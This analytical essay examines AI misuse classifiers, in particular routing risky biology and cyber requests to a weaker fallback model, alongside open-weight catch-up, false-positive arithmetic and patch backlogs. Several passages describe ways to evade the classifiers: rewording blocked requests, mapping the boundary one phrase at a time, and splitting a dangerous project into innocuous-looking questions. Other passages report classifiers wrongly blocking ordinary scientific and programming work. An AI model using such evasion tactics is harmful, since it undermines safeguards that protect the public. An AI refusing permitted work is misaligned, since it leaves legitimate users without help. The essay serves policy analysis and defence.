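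Attackers also need time to adopt a new tool, but they can do it quickly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that within ten days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it. In August, researchers at the company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But the hackers whose prompt histories Cisco's researchers collected mostly used closed models, although open ones were free to download. They apparently still found a closed model with a weak safeguard more useful.

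### Is the battle unwinnable?

Uren concludes from the progress of open models that nobody can keep dangerous ones from bad actors. He argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model. The man who breached 14 companies with older Claude and GPT models could now get the same automation from Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on his own computer. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe says he thinks few organised criminals are held back by a single hard task, but many would gain from a private assistant that helps with all their tasks.

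Both are persuasive about everyday crime. But if Qwen is good enough for this burglar, he doesn't need Fable 5, and its classifier won't stop him. The classifier matters for attacks that weaker models can't carry out, and Uren's evidence about those was thinner in June. He cited an evaluation in which the open model Kimi 2.5 did well on structured security tasks but did worse than closed models at finding and exploiting flaws. GLM-5.3 has strengthened his case considerably since then.

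Uren is probably right that the battle is unwinnable over several years, but in the same newsletter he gives the best reason to think it's still worth fighting. Police disrupted the Bumblebee malware network in May 2024, and it was back by October. Uren still approves of such operations because criminals have to spend time and effort rebuilding, and he compares the work to mowing a lawn. A classifier that denies criminals a skill for five months could be worth having for the same reason. The comparison is imperfect because a classifier gets in honest people's way every day, while a police raid affects them little.

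Just Security argues that safeguards can work as a strategy only if every model with the dangerous capability has them, including Chinese open-weight models, and that this will take regulation and negotiation. This must be correct for permanent protection, but it is too strict a test of whether one company's classifier does any good today. As long as Fable 5 can do things no unrestricted model can, blocking them denies attackers those capabilities.

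The demand is also hard to meet, because a developer can't attach a classifier to weights that anyone can copy. The demand therefore comes close to asking developers never to publish dangerous open models, which some people do want. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes the safety researcher Papadatos as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". It also reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models apparently excludes open ones. A ban in one country would do little to stop criminals elsewhere who already have a copy.

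Lambert opposes a general ban for a related reason. He argues that if the United States stopped building open models, another country would become the centre of the technology. He also expects the best open models to fall further behind closed ones in general ability, contrary to the assumption that the gap will stay the same or close. He calls a delay of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing" because it lets people study a new capability in a few closed systems before everyone has it.

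The measurements partly support Lambert. Epoch AI's general lag grew from three months to four, but that could be noise. The lag in hacking shrank in AISI's tests, which fits his expectation that open models would stay closer to the frontier in coding, where there is plenty of public training data. Epoch AI's general figures are well below his six months, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall, a model six months older, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a general gap of four to eight months. The cyber lags, at four to seven months, have been near or below the bottom of the range he welcomed. He admitted in April that Mythos made him less sure than earlier scares had, and that hacking might be a point beyond which releasing an open model becomes "morally grey". His view that a delay is valuable doesn't depend on its exact length, but defenders can do much less in four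 months than in eighteen.

### The rising fallback

As open models catch up, the fallback model has also been getting stronger. Within two months of Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for biology requests. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less useful to a malicious user than Fable 5.

That comparison shows only that routing is safer than letting Fable 5 answer. For routing to keep risk low, the fallback also has to add little to what an attacker could get elsewhere. In the notation used earlier, where W is the ability of the fallback and U that of the best unrestricted model, the fallback's own contribution is

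max(0, W − U)

ExploitBench scores give a rough estimate of how much a hacker would gain from Opus 4.8 over models he can download. In June, Opus 4.8 without its outer safeguards scored about 17 points higher than GLM-5.2, so an attacker who was routed to Opus 4.8 and got past its safeguards could have gained a good deal. Kimi K3 cut the lead to 6 points, and GLM-5.3 eliminated it about eleven weeks after Fable 5's launch, not far from the 60 days in the invented example. The scores come from different testers, and a single benchmark is limited evidence. Even so, Opus 4.8 probably now offers a hacker little beyond what downloadable models do, which was less clearly true when Anthropic chose it as the fallback.

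By the same reasoning, Anthropic could replace Opus 4.8 with a somewhat more capable fallback model for cyber requests at little extra risk. It would first have to show that the new model is no better than GLM-5.3 at developing exploits across a range of tasks. It should test the fallback with its own safeguards off, since someone determined enough to attack one safeguard may well attack the next. Anthropic has found that, with safeguards off, its public models can turn security fixes into working exploits, though fewer than Mythos Preview, which produced 8 from 18 Firefox fixes.

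The test should also reproduce the handover, because the fallback model takes over in the same conversation. In Anthropic's ExploitBench run, the classifiers triggered after 27 steps on average. If the earlier steps remain visible, a weaker model may be able to finish work it couldn't have started, and testing Opus in a new conversation would miss this.

For biology, nobody outside Anthropic can make even the rough estimate, because U has no public score on the long research tasks that matter. The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was harmless if open models were already as useful to a weapons programme as Opus 5, or if Opus 5 is too weak to help one. Anthropic's explanation of the change includes no test results for Opus 5 that would establish either. The stakes also differ from those in hacking, where a fallback that is slightly too capable may lead to some extra break-ins before open models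 make the difference irrelevant. In virology, it might supply the missing step to a group that needs help only once.

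## The argument that narrow routing keeps frontier capability for most users

Most people who use Fable 5 want help with software, contracts or spreadsheets and never ask it about viruses or exploits. The main argument for routing starts from this and has four steps:

1. The most serious misuse risk lies in a few subjects, chiefly hacking and biology.
2. Most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with those subjects.
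3. A classifier can separate the risky requests from the rest well enough.
4. Without such a filter, the developer would have to withhold the whole model.

If all four are true, a minority of users get weaker answers to some of their questions and everyone else gets the strongest model available. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives this reason for having two versions of one model: the safeguards on Fable allow the company to offer it to all users.

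There is good evidence that most use falls outside the risky subjects, but much weaker evidence that a classifier separates risky requests from the rest well. The best-known figure from Fable 5's launch is barely relevant to the second claim.

### What users would have had instead

Anthropic could have withheld the model. Axios noted at launch that the company had withheld Mythos Preview less than three months earlier.

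The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends Fable's safeguards on the grounds that the alternative was for the public to use Opus for everything. He thought the classifiers fired on about 5% of an ordinary user's queries, and he wanted Anthropic to cut that to 1% and then to 0.1%. He also found the range of biology blocks sometimes comical. But he thinks users who complain about the 5% rate are comparing Fable with a better-tuned version that nobody could yet offer. Users who disliked Fable's terms could also keep using Opus 4.8 under the old ones.

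Compared with withholding the model, releasing it with narrow routing leaves no user worse off. A biologist whose every question goes to Opus has roughly what she had before the launch, while a programmer whose requests aren't rerouted has a better model. But this comparison leaves out people who don't use the model. If an attacker gets past the classifier and shuts down a hospital, its patients would have been safer had Anthropic withheld the model.

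The argument also leaves out other ways of releasing a frontier model. OpenAI sells Astra to the public with a monitor that blocks high-risk answers without rerouting requests to a weaker model. The classifier therefore makes a public release possible, and routing softens the effect on the people it flags. Anthropic called a fallback answer "a far better experience than an outright refusal". That is probably right, and it also means users will tolerate a much broader filter than they would if every flag ended in a refusal.

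Anthropic could also have waited for a better filter, which it estimated would have taken weeks or months. Anthropic has an interest in that estimate because it justifies the early release, but the dates are consistent with it. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, and Anthropic announced a much narrower biology classifier on 7 August, 59 days later. The suspension took up 18 of those days, so the early release gave the public about six extra weeks with Fable 5.

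How much those weeks were worth depends on how far Fable was ahead of Opus. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the clearest figures, though for a later pair of models. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% with its safeguards on and Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, the scores were much closer, at 49.1% and 45.5%. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work. Many users would therefore lose little if the company withheld Fable. The people who need Fable have unusually hard problems, and they include biologists and security researchers whose requests the classifiers send to Opus.

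The same set of results includes a rare direct comparison of one model with and without the public safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, the model scored 74.6% with the safeguards (Fable 5.2) and 75.3% without them (Mythos 5.2). If the test is typical of scientific work, the safeguards make almost no difference to most scientists. But the comparison doesn't show the effect on biologists, whom the safeguards affect most, if the test contains little biology.

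### How often Fable falls back

On launch day, Anthropic reported that, in early data, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Those sessions must therefore have taken place before the general public had the model, presumably among employees and customers with early access.

The figure counts sessions with at least one fallback, not individual requests. If every session contained 20 requests and flags fell at random, a 5% session rate would mean the classifiers flagged only about one request in 400. But a person who opened 20 such sessions in a month would have a 64% chance of at least one fallback.

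Flags are spread unevenly across users, though. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sessions, biologists open 20, security workers open 10 and everyone else opens 970. If the classifiers flag all 20 of the biologists' sessions, 9 of the security workers' and 10 of the others, the overall rate is 3.9%, and the developer can truthfully report a rate below 5%. But the rate is 100% for the biologists and about 1% for users outside the two fields.

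Outside tests found a similar pattern. According to the deeplearning.ai article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions in biology and cybersecurity. Vals published one set of scores that included Opus's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure, which a customer choosing a model for biology would want to see.

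In a small independent test by seconds0, how often the classifiers blocked questions varied widely by subject. The test gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable's safeguards blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus answered all 120.

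These rates are rough because each subject had only 15 questions, so a subject with no blocks could still have a true rate as high as 18%. Even so, a filter that tracked danger should have blocked virology far more often than school biology, and this one didn't. The zero rate for computer security seems to conflict with the Vals AI result. The most likely explanation is that the classifiers let textbook security questions through and blocked practical tasks.

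### Who complained

The complaints came mostly from the groups one would expect from the tests. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, a less reliable source, reports that disease modeler Mike Famulare's conversation switched to Opus on his first turn. Some observers guessed that the system was judging users by their history and profile. The classifiers do read stored memory and attached files along with the message, so they could be reading cancer research even when a cancer researcher sends only a greeting.

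Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had announced the month before that he was joining Anthropic, thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026).

Programmers had more to complain about in July, after Anthropic added the classifier that ended the suspension. it-daily's *False Positives* describes a case in which Fable would not look for unused lines of code without first switching to Opus. C, C++ and Rust programmers seemed to be affected most. Words such as "vulnerable", "hook" and "unsafe", which is an ordinary keyword in Rust, could trigger a flag. The problem continued into the autumn. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* mentions that Fable 5.1 treated a plain request to log in to a cloud server as high-risk, although Fable had set up the cloud account itself.

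These stories don't show how often requests fall back to a weaker model, because people whose requests go through have no reason to post about it. But Anthropic itself tells users to expect "high fallback rates" in security work and advises professional biologists against relying on Fable 5 or 5.1 at all.

That advice also makes the average harder to interpret, because the fallback rate can fall when affected users leave. If the 20 biologists in the invented example stop using Fable, the flagged share falls from 3.9% to about 1.9%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

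### The August update and later cuts

In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. Users could then ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help them study biology with much less risk of a fallback to a weaker model, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical tasks.

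Anthropic measured the resulting cut of about 85% itself, by comparing the number of biology-related fallbacks across its products before and after the update. Working biologists probably gained much less. As an invented example, suppose that out of every 100 biology fallbacks before the update, 90 came from questions about health and homework and 10 from professional research. If the new classifier lets through 85 of the everyday questions and none of the professional ones, fallbacks fall by 85% but researchers see no improvement. This pattern matches what Anthropic described, since virology, toxicology and molecular design all stayed restricted.

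Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same 85% figure for medical and biology questions when Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. This is most likely the August improvement again, measured from June, so multiplying the two figures would probably count one improvement twice.

In early testing on three of its products, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. These are the most recent figures, reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Fable 5.1 blocked about as much biology as Fable 5 did after the August update, Fable 5.2 would trigger about 9 biology fallbacks for every 100 in June.

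If nearly all blocks were in these two fields, cybersecurity must have made up about three-quarters of them under Fable 5.1, because only that mix of the 60% and 40% figures gives 55%. Most of the mockery at launch was about biology, but by November security and programming probably accounted for most of the interruptions.

TecnoAndroid calls the blocks that disappeared "unnecessary", but the figures in Help Net Security cover blocks of every kind, and some of the missing ones may have been correct. Anthropic uses the term "false positive" in two ways. Its technical document for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, and also a wider cyber safety margin. Anthropic can claim both because the document defines a false positive as a use "the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes harmless requests inside the margin because Anthropic meant to block them.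 Its August post on biology does call such requests false positives. Under the first definition, a developer can lower its false positive rate by widening the margin, even though users with harmless questions inside it still get Opus.

### A base-rate example

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag honest people, because attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and the classifier catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of the rest. That gives 95 correct flags and 49,995 wrong ones, so only 0.19% of the 50,090 flags are correct.

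In general, if π is the malicious share of sessions, s the share of malicious sessions that the classifier catches and f the share of honest ones that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Because attackers account for a tiny share of sessions, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on how often the classifier flags honest sessions. If the developer narrows the classifier so that it flags 1% of honest sessions and still catches 95 attackers, the share of correct flags rises to 0.94%.

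| Classifier | Honest sessions flagged | Attackers caught | Attackers missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 49,995 | 95 | 5 | 0.19% |
| Narrow, catch rate holds at 95% | 9,999 | 95 | 5 | 0.94% |
| Narrow, catch rate falls to 80% | 9,999 | 80 | 20 | 0.79% |

With the broad classifier, a reviewer would have to look through more than 500 honest users' sessions to find one attacker. A flag alone is therefore no reason to suspect anyone, and a company that closed every flagged account would soon have few customers. Routing is a suitable response to such weak evidence because it has so little effect on the user.

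The classifier in the last row is the most worrying. Its flags are four times as accurate as the broad classifier's, but it misses four times as many attackers. Someone who saw only the complaints and the fallback rate would call it a great improvement. Compared with the broad classifier, it wrongly flags 39,996 fewer honest sessions and misses 15 more attackers, which is about 2,700 sessions spared for each additional attacker missed. That tradeoff could be good if the attackers write ordinary malware, but it is terrible if even one of them is working on a pathogen.

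Attackers can also reword a blocked request and try again. If a classifier caught 95% of wordings and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 20 wordings would have a 64% chance of at least one success. If it caught 80%, the chance would be about 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that catches one wording will often catch the next, but a modest fall in the catch rate still matters much more against someone persistent.

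### Does the catch rate hold when a classifier narrows?

Narrower routing may let more attackers through, depending on how the developer narrows it. The simplest way is to keep the same classifier but raise the score a request needs to be flagged. This can never catch more attackers, and it will usually catch fewer, because some malicious requests get middling scores too. The other way is to train a classifier that is better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones, which can reduce wrong flags without letting more attackers through.

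Anthropic says the August update moved the boundary, so that content in the safety margin which had triggered a fallback no longer did, and that the retrained classifier was also better at seeing subtle differences. The company gave a figure for the fall in fallbacks but not for the catch rate, saying only that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. "Generally" could mean 99% or 85%, and the base-rate example shows how much that difference matters.

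Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1, Help Net Security reports. This is plausible, because most of the questions the company has released from the safety margin are about symptoms and school biology, and Fable's help with those would be of little use to a weapons programme. But a careful attacker would also hide in the margin, by splitting a dangerous project into questions that a student might ask. Reducing the margin doesn't weaken the safeguards against people who ask openly for something dangerous, but it may weaken them considerably against people who disguise their requests. A convincing test would have skilled attackers work on the old and the new classifier for the same number of hours, with the same goals.

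### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic's original, hidden safeguard against frontier model development was very narrow. The company estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguard would have made answers worse by rewriting requests, shifting the model's internal activations or lightly retraining the model. Willison (2026) believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

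Understanding AI reported that Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Their objection had little to do with how many people the plan affected. A university group that gets a poor result when testing the model has to know whether the model itself is weak or a safeguard weakened it. Lambert wrote that a model which becomes less intelligent without his being told is "categorically misaligned".

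When Anthropic reversed the policy, it explained why it had kept the safeguard secret, in a statement that thezvi quotes. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time, and that an invisible safeguard can be much more selective. Anthropic therefore warned that the visible version would produce more false positives until it had improved the classifiers.

A notice that the model has switched lets an honest user rephrase the question or apply for verified access, but it also helps an attacker map the classifier's boundary. He can change one phrase at a time and watch whether the answer comes from Fable or Opus. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher, who was probably joking, as saying that Fable would help with his work provided he kept adding "for safety reasons" and never wrote "improve". To withstand such probing, the developer has to set the boundary some distance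 from the requests it wants to stop, so the classifier also reroutes the harmless requests in between.

Mowshowitz still thinks the secret version was indefensible. It may have affected only 0.03% of queries, but far more people would have wondered, whenever an answer looked strange, whether their query was one of them. Willison (2026) welcomed the change and thought Anthropic should have dropped all its restrictions on AI development. He has a good case, because those restrictions protect Anthropic's business at least as obviously as they protect the public. Anthropic has a stronger reason to restrict requests about biology and hacking, and as long as it does so openly, even a very good classifier will still block some harmless requests.

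### How narrow the routing is

The launch figure of under 5% supports the second step of the argument, that most use lies outside the risky subjects, but has almost no bearing on the third, that a classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A crude filter that sent every question about biology or security to Opus would also leave most sessions unaffected, because most sessions are about other things. Fable 5 began with something close to this in biology.

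Most users, such as lawyers and web developers, get the full model whether the biology filter is precise or crude, as long as it affects only biology requests. Broad early blocking therefore supports the claim that routing keeps frontier capability for most users, but weakens the claim that the routing was narrow. It would be more accurate to say that at launch Anthropic blocked public use of the full model for a whole subject so it could release the model for other subjects sooner. Programmers were affected more than lawyers because code unrelated to attacks can still contain the same terms.

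The record since then is better for the defenders of narrow routing. Biology blocks have fallen twice. Cyber blocks rose in July and then fell sharply in November, even though Fable 5.2's parent model is better at finding flaws than its predecessors. If the catch rates have held, the third step is becoming true for everyday questions. It is still untrue for professional research, and Anthropic says the classifiers still send many biology and cyber queries to Opus.

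Counting sessions also gives each one equal weight. Anthropic believes AI can do the most good in biology and medicine, which is where the public model helps least. If a vaccine researcher's day of work is worth more to the world than a day spent on spreadsheet formulas, 5% of sessions may account for much more than 5% of the benefit. Verification programmes can restore some of that benefit for the researchers Anthropic accepts.

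The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objects to the arrangement on political grounds in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, but warns that less friendly companies could use the precedent to control who gets access to AI and what kind of answers they receive. The hidden safeguard gives that warning some weight, because a company with a good reputation for safety tried this against its competitors and dropped the plan only after a public outcry.

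Mowshowitz's comparison has also become less simple since June, when he could tell dissatisfied users that Opus 4.8 was still available on its old terms. Anthropic now also routes exploit and penetration-testing requests from its newer Opus models to Opus 4.8, so a security researcher who switches from Fable to the best Opus model will often still get answers from Opus 4.8.

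## Whether the time gained produces lasting protection

If Fable's classifiers hold, they delay misuse until an open model can do the same damage. For hacking, that delay has recently been four to seven months. A hospital that changes nothing during the delay will be just as easy to break into afterwards, so lasting protection depends on the repairs people make before it ends. In 2026 some large software makers fixed many flaws, but open-source projects received reports of flaws much faster than they could fix them. In biology, the most useful defences take years to put in place.

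### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the period when a few frontier models have a dangerous capability but most attackers don't. During this period, defenders can see what is coming and prepare for it.

Toner offers this as an alternative to a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft and putting safeguards on models. She accepts that each measure may be useful but objects to relying on them indefinitely. As a capability gets cheaper to reproduce, authorities would have to watch ever more people, and she thinks this would fail and damage freedom in the process.

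A buffer can be lengthened at either end. Safeguards and delayed open releases push back the date when everyone has the capability. Better forecasting brings forward the date when defenders know they need to act. If t_w is the date of the warning and t_s the date when the capability spreads, the buffer is

B = t_s − t_w

If the defenders need a time L to prepare, they are exposed for

max(0, L − B)

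A hypothetical hospital needs six months to replace its weak systems and gets one month's warning, so it is exposed for five months. A classifier that delays attackers by five months removes that exposure. If the hospital needs three years, the same classifier still spares it five months of exposure but leaves it exposed for 30. This calculation assumes that the hospital starts work on the day of the warning and doesn't slow down because it has more time.

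Toner doesn't claim that buffers will always be long enough. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She still thinks preparing is a better use of effort than trying to keep the capability restricted.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues sort the preparations by where they interrupt an attack. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, an attacker uses it, the attack does initial harm, and wider damage follows. A classifier acts on the spread, and adaptation acts on the later steps.

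Avoidance makes an attack less likely to happen, for instance through international agreements that help police catch hackers abroad. Defence makes an attack less likely to succeed, and includes fixing software flaws before anyone can exploit them. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack. For a hospital, that might mean backup power and a rehearsed plan for restoring its computers.

The expected loss from attacks is the number of attacks multiplied by the success rate and the cost of each success. If hospitals in a region face 40 attacks a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs $5 million, the expected loss is $20 million a year. Halving all three factors would cut it to $2.5 million, an eighth of the original. A programme that only repairs software leaves two of the three unchanged.

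*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi's post in the newsletter AI Resilience, gives road safety as a past success. Deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. The example is encouraging except for the time it took. Bernardi and colleagues also mention smoking, where societies took decades to act on dangers they already understood.

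### What Glasswing found and what got fixed

Cybersecurity is the best test so far of whether people can use the time gained, because Project Glasswing gave defenders Mythos Preview two months before the public could use a comparable model. Two figures from the project's May 2026 report often appear together, although they come from different sets of software.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own products. It didn't say how many of these the partners had fixed. The 75 patches that Aspen Digital highlights come from Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws there. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about an estimated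 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75 of those, or about 14%.

The partners' total is now much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The report doesn't include a count of repairs, so the largest discovery figure doesn't show how much safer the software became.

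The open-source scan has better records. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's public dashboard as it stood on 22 May, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the number reviewed by then. Anthropic (2026) reports the later counts in the dashboard's November version.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
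| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent roughly 21 reports a day and maintainers released about three fixes a day. At that rate, clearing the November backlog alone would take almost four years.

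The true backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, at some maintainers' request, and some of those will be false alarms. Anthropic also misses fixes that maintainers release quietly. But the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The dashboard's figure of 629 instead covers every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released fix. By either count, far fewer flaws have been fixed than found.

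Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the low number of patches: most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw, some fixes had gone uncounted, and the people making repairs were already overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) mentions that Anthropic still hasn't made public some serious reports it filed more than 90 days ago.

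The danger of the unrepaired flaws is harder to establish. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and complained that Anthropic withheld the details. Some details released since then suggest that the model overrates the severity of flaws. Help Net Security reports figures that Echo, a software supply chain company, compiled on 27 published flaws. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after independent review. To exploit one of the flaws, an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal password.

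VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and it concludes that the danger was overstated. That may be right, but attackers would also have exploited few flaws if the head start had worked, because Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them before attackers learn of them.

### Why repair sets the pace

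A model can find a suspected software flaw in minutes. A person then has to reproduce it, decide whether it matters, write a fix that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. According to Anthropic, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

Organizations fix flaws much faster when they find them in their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies that scanned their own software with Anthropic's tool patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. The tool used Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model. These companies pay staff to make repairs, while many open-source projects rely on volunteers, who may not have time to act on the reports they receive.

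In October Anthropic launched a free scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and check the findings themselves, because it couldn't hire enough reviewers. This removes one bottleneck but moves the work to maintainers, who have even less time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* describes the result at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of 34 reports that its maintainer had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. The dashboard's 94% accuracy figure covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed.

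A patch doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's study fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as actively exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median repair took 43 days. As Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out, the data predate the surge in AI-assisted bug-hunting, so that surge can't explain the decline.

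Attackers have sped up in the meantime. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites an average time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation of 2.3 years in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. Attackers can also use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. GLM-5.3, an open model, broke into Firefox this way in the autumn, after Mozilla had written a fix but before it had delivered it, although Mozilla had used its head start about as well as anyone.

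The gap is widest for the equipment that runs power stations and waterworks. In a survey that IAPS cites, only 15% of organisations with such equipment applied patches at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff, and about as many feared the downtime. Some of the equipment is so old that it no longer gets patches. IAPS noted in the spring that Glasswing appeared to leave out the main manufacturers of these systems. The programme that replaced it in October has a tier for organisations that test power grids and flight systems. That helps to find flaws, but patching them has always been harder.

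Anthropic has responded to the backlog by shortening its deadlines. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. It argues that if one model can find a flaw, another soon will, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. Its own ledger gives this some support. Duplicates rose from two to 1,670 between September and November, though irregular updates may account for part of the jump. Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, is also moving to 30 days by 2028. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers are "just going to burn out and give up".

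These deadlines indicate how much of the buffer remains. The 90-day window rested on the assumption that a privately reported flaw would stay private for months, which two of the best-informed organisations in the field no longer believe.

Repairs last longer when they don't depend on finding every flaw. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an Anthropic project that looked for code needlessly exposed to strangers. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, anyone on the internet could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was switched off by default. The developers closed this off, and about a fifth of the code is now out of reach for people who haven't logged in. A flaw in that code no longer gives a stranger a way in, even if nobody finds it. If defenders use the buffer to make changes like this,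 the benefit should outlast the next model. Work on individual flaws is more likely to need repeating, because a stronger model will find flaws that Mythos missed.

The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* predicts that efforts that only find and report flaws will fail if they ignore whether a project has the staff and habits to respond. Funding maintainers would probably have produced more patches than finding 10,000 flaws, though it would have been a less exciting announcement.

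### Biology takes longer

Toner's list of biological defences includes screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert and offers the list only as a sketch. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

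Screening is the quickest of these to improve. A laboratory that needs a gene usually orders it from a company that makes DNA, and the company can compare the order with dangerous sequences before shipping it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign known toxins so that screening programs might not recognise them, and many of the redesigned sequences got through. The researchers warned the software makers before publishing, and the makers used this small adaptation buffer to update their programs, which then caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to work.

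Government policy has moved more slowly. The Biden administration drew up rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy DNA from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, but the officials missed the deadline. If safeguards delay an attacker's access to a model by only a few months, a policy delay like this can easily use up the time gained.

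Vaccines take longer still. The first authorised covid vaccine arrived about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was very fast by past standards. CEPI, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut this to 100 days. Developers can't finish a vaccine against an unknown pathogen in advance, so the time gained is mainly useful for building factories, testing general vaccine methods and stockpiling masks, each of which takes several years.

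A delay of months can still matter in biology, but for a different reason than in hacking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the defences need five years, the buffer is one year, and an attack that would kill a million people happens on average once in ten years while the world is exposed. The four years of exposure give a 33% chance of at least one attack, and five more months of delay reduce this to 30%. Most of the danger remains, but because each year of exposure causes 100,000 deaths on average, the delay saves about 42,000 lives in expectation. The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic accepts so many false positives in biology, although the calculation holds only if no unrestricted model gives the same help in those five months.

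### Removing the dangerous knowledge

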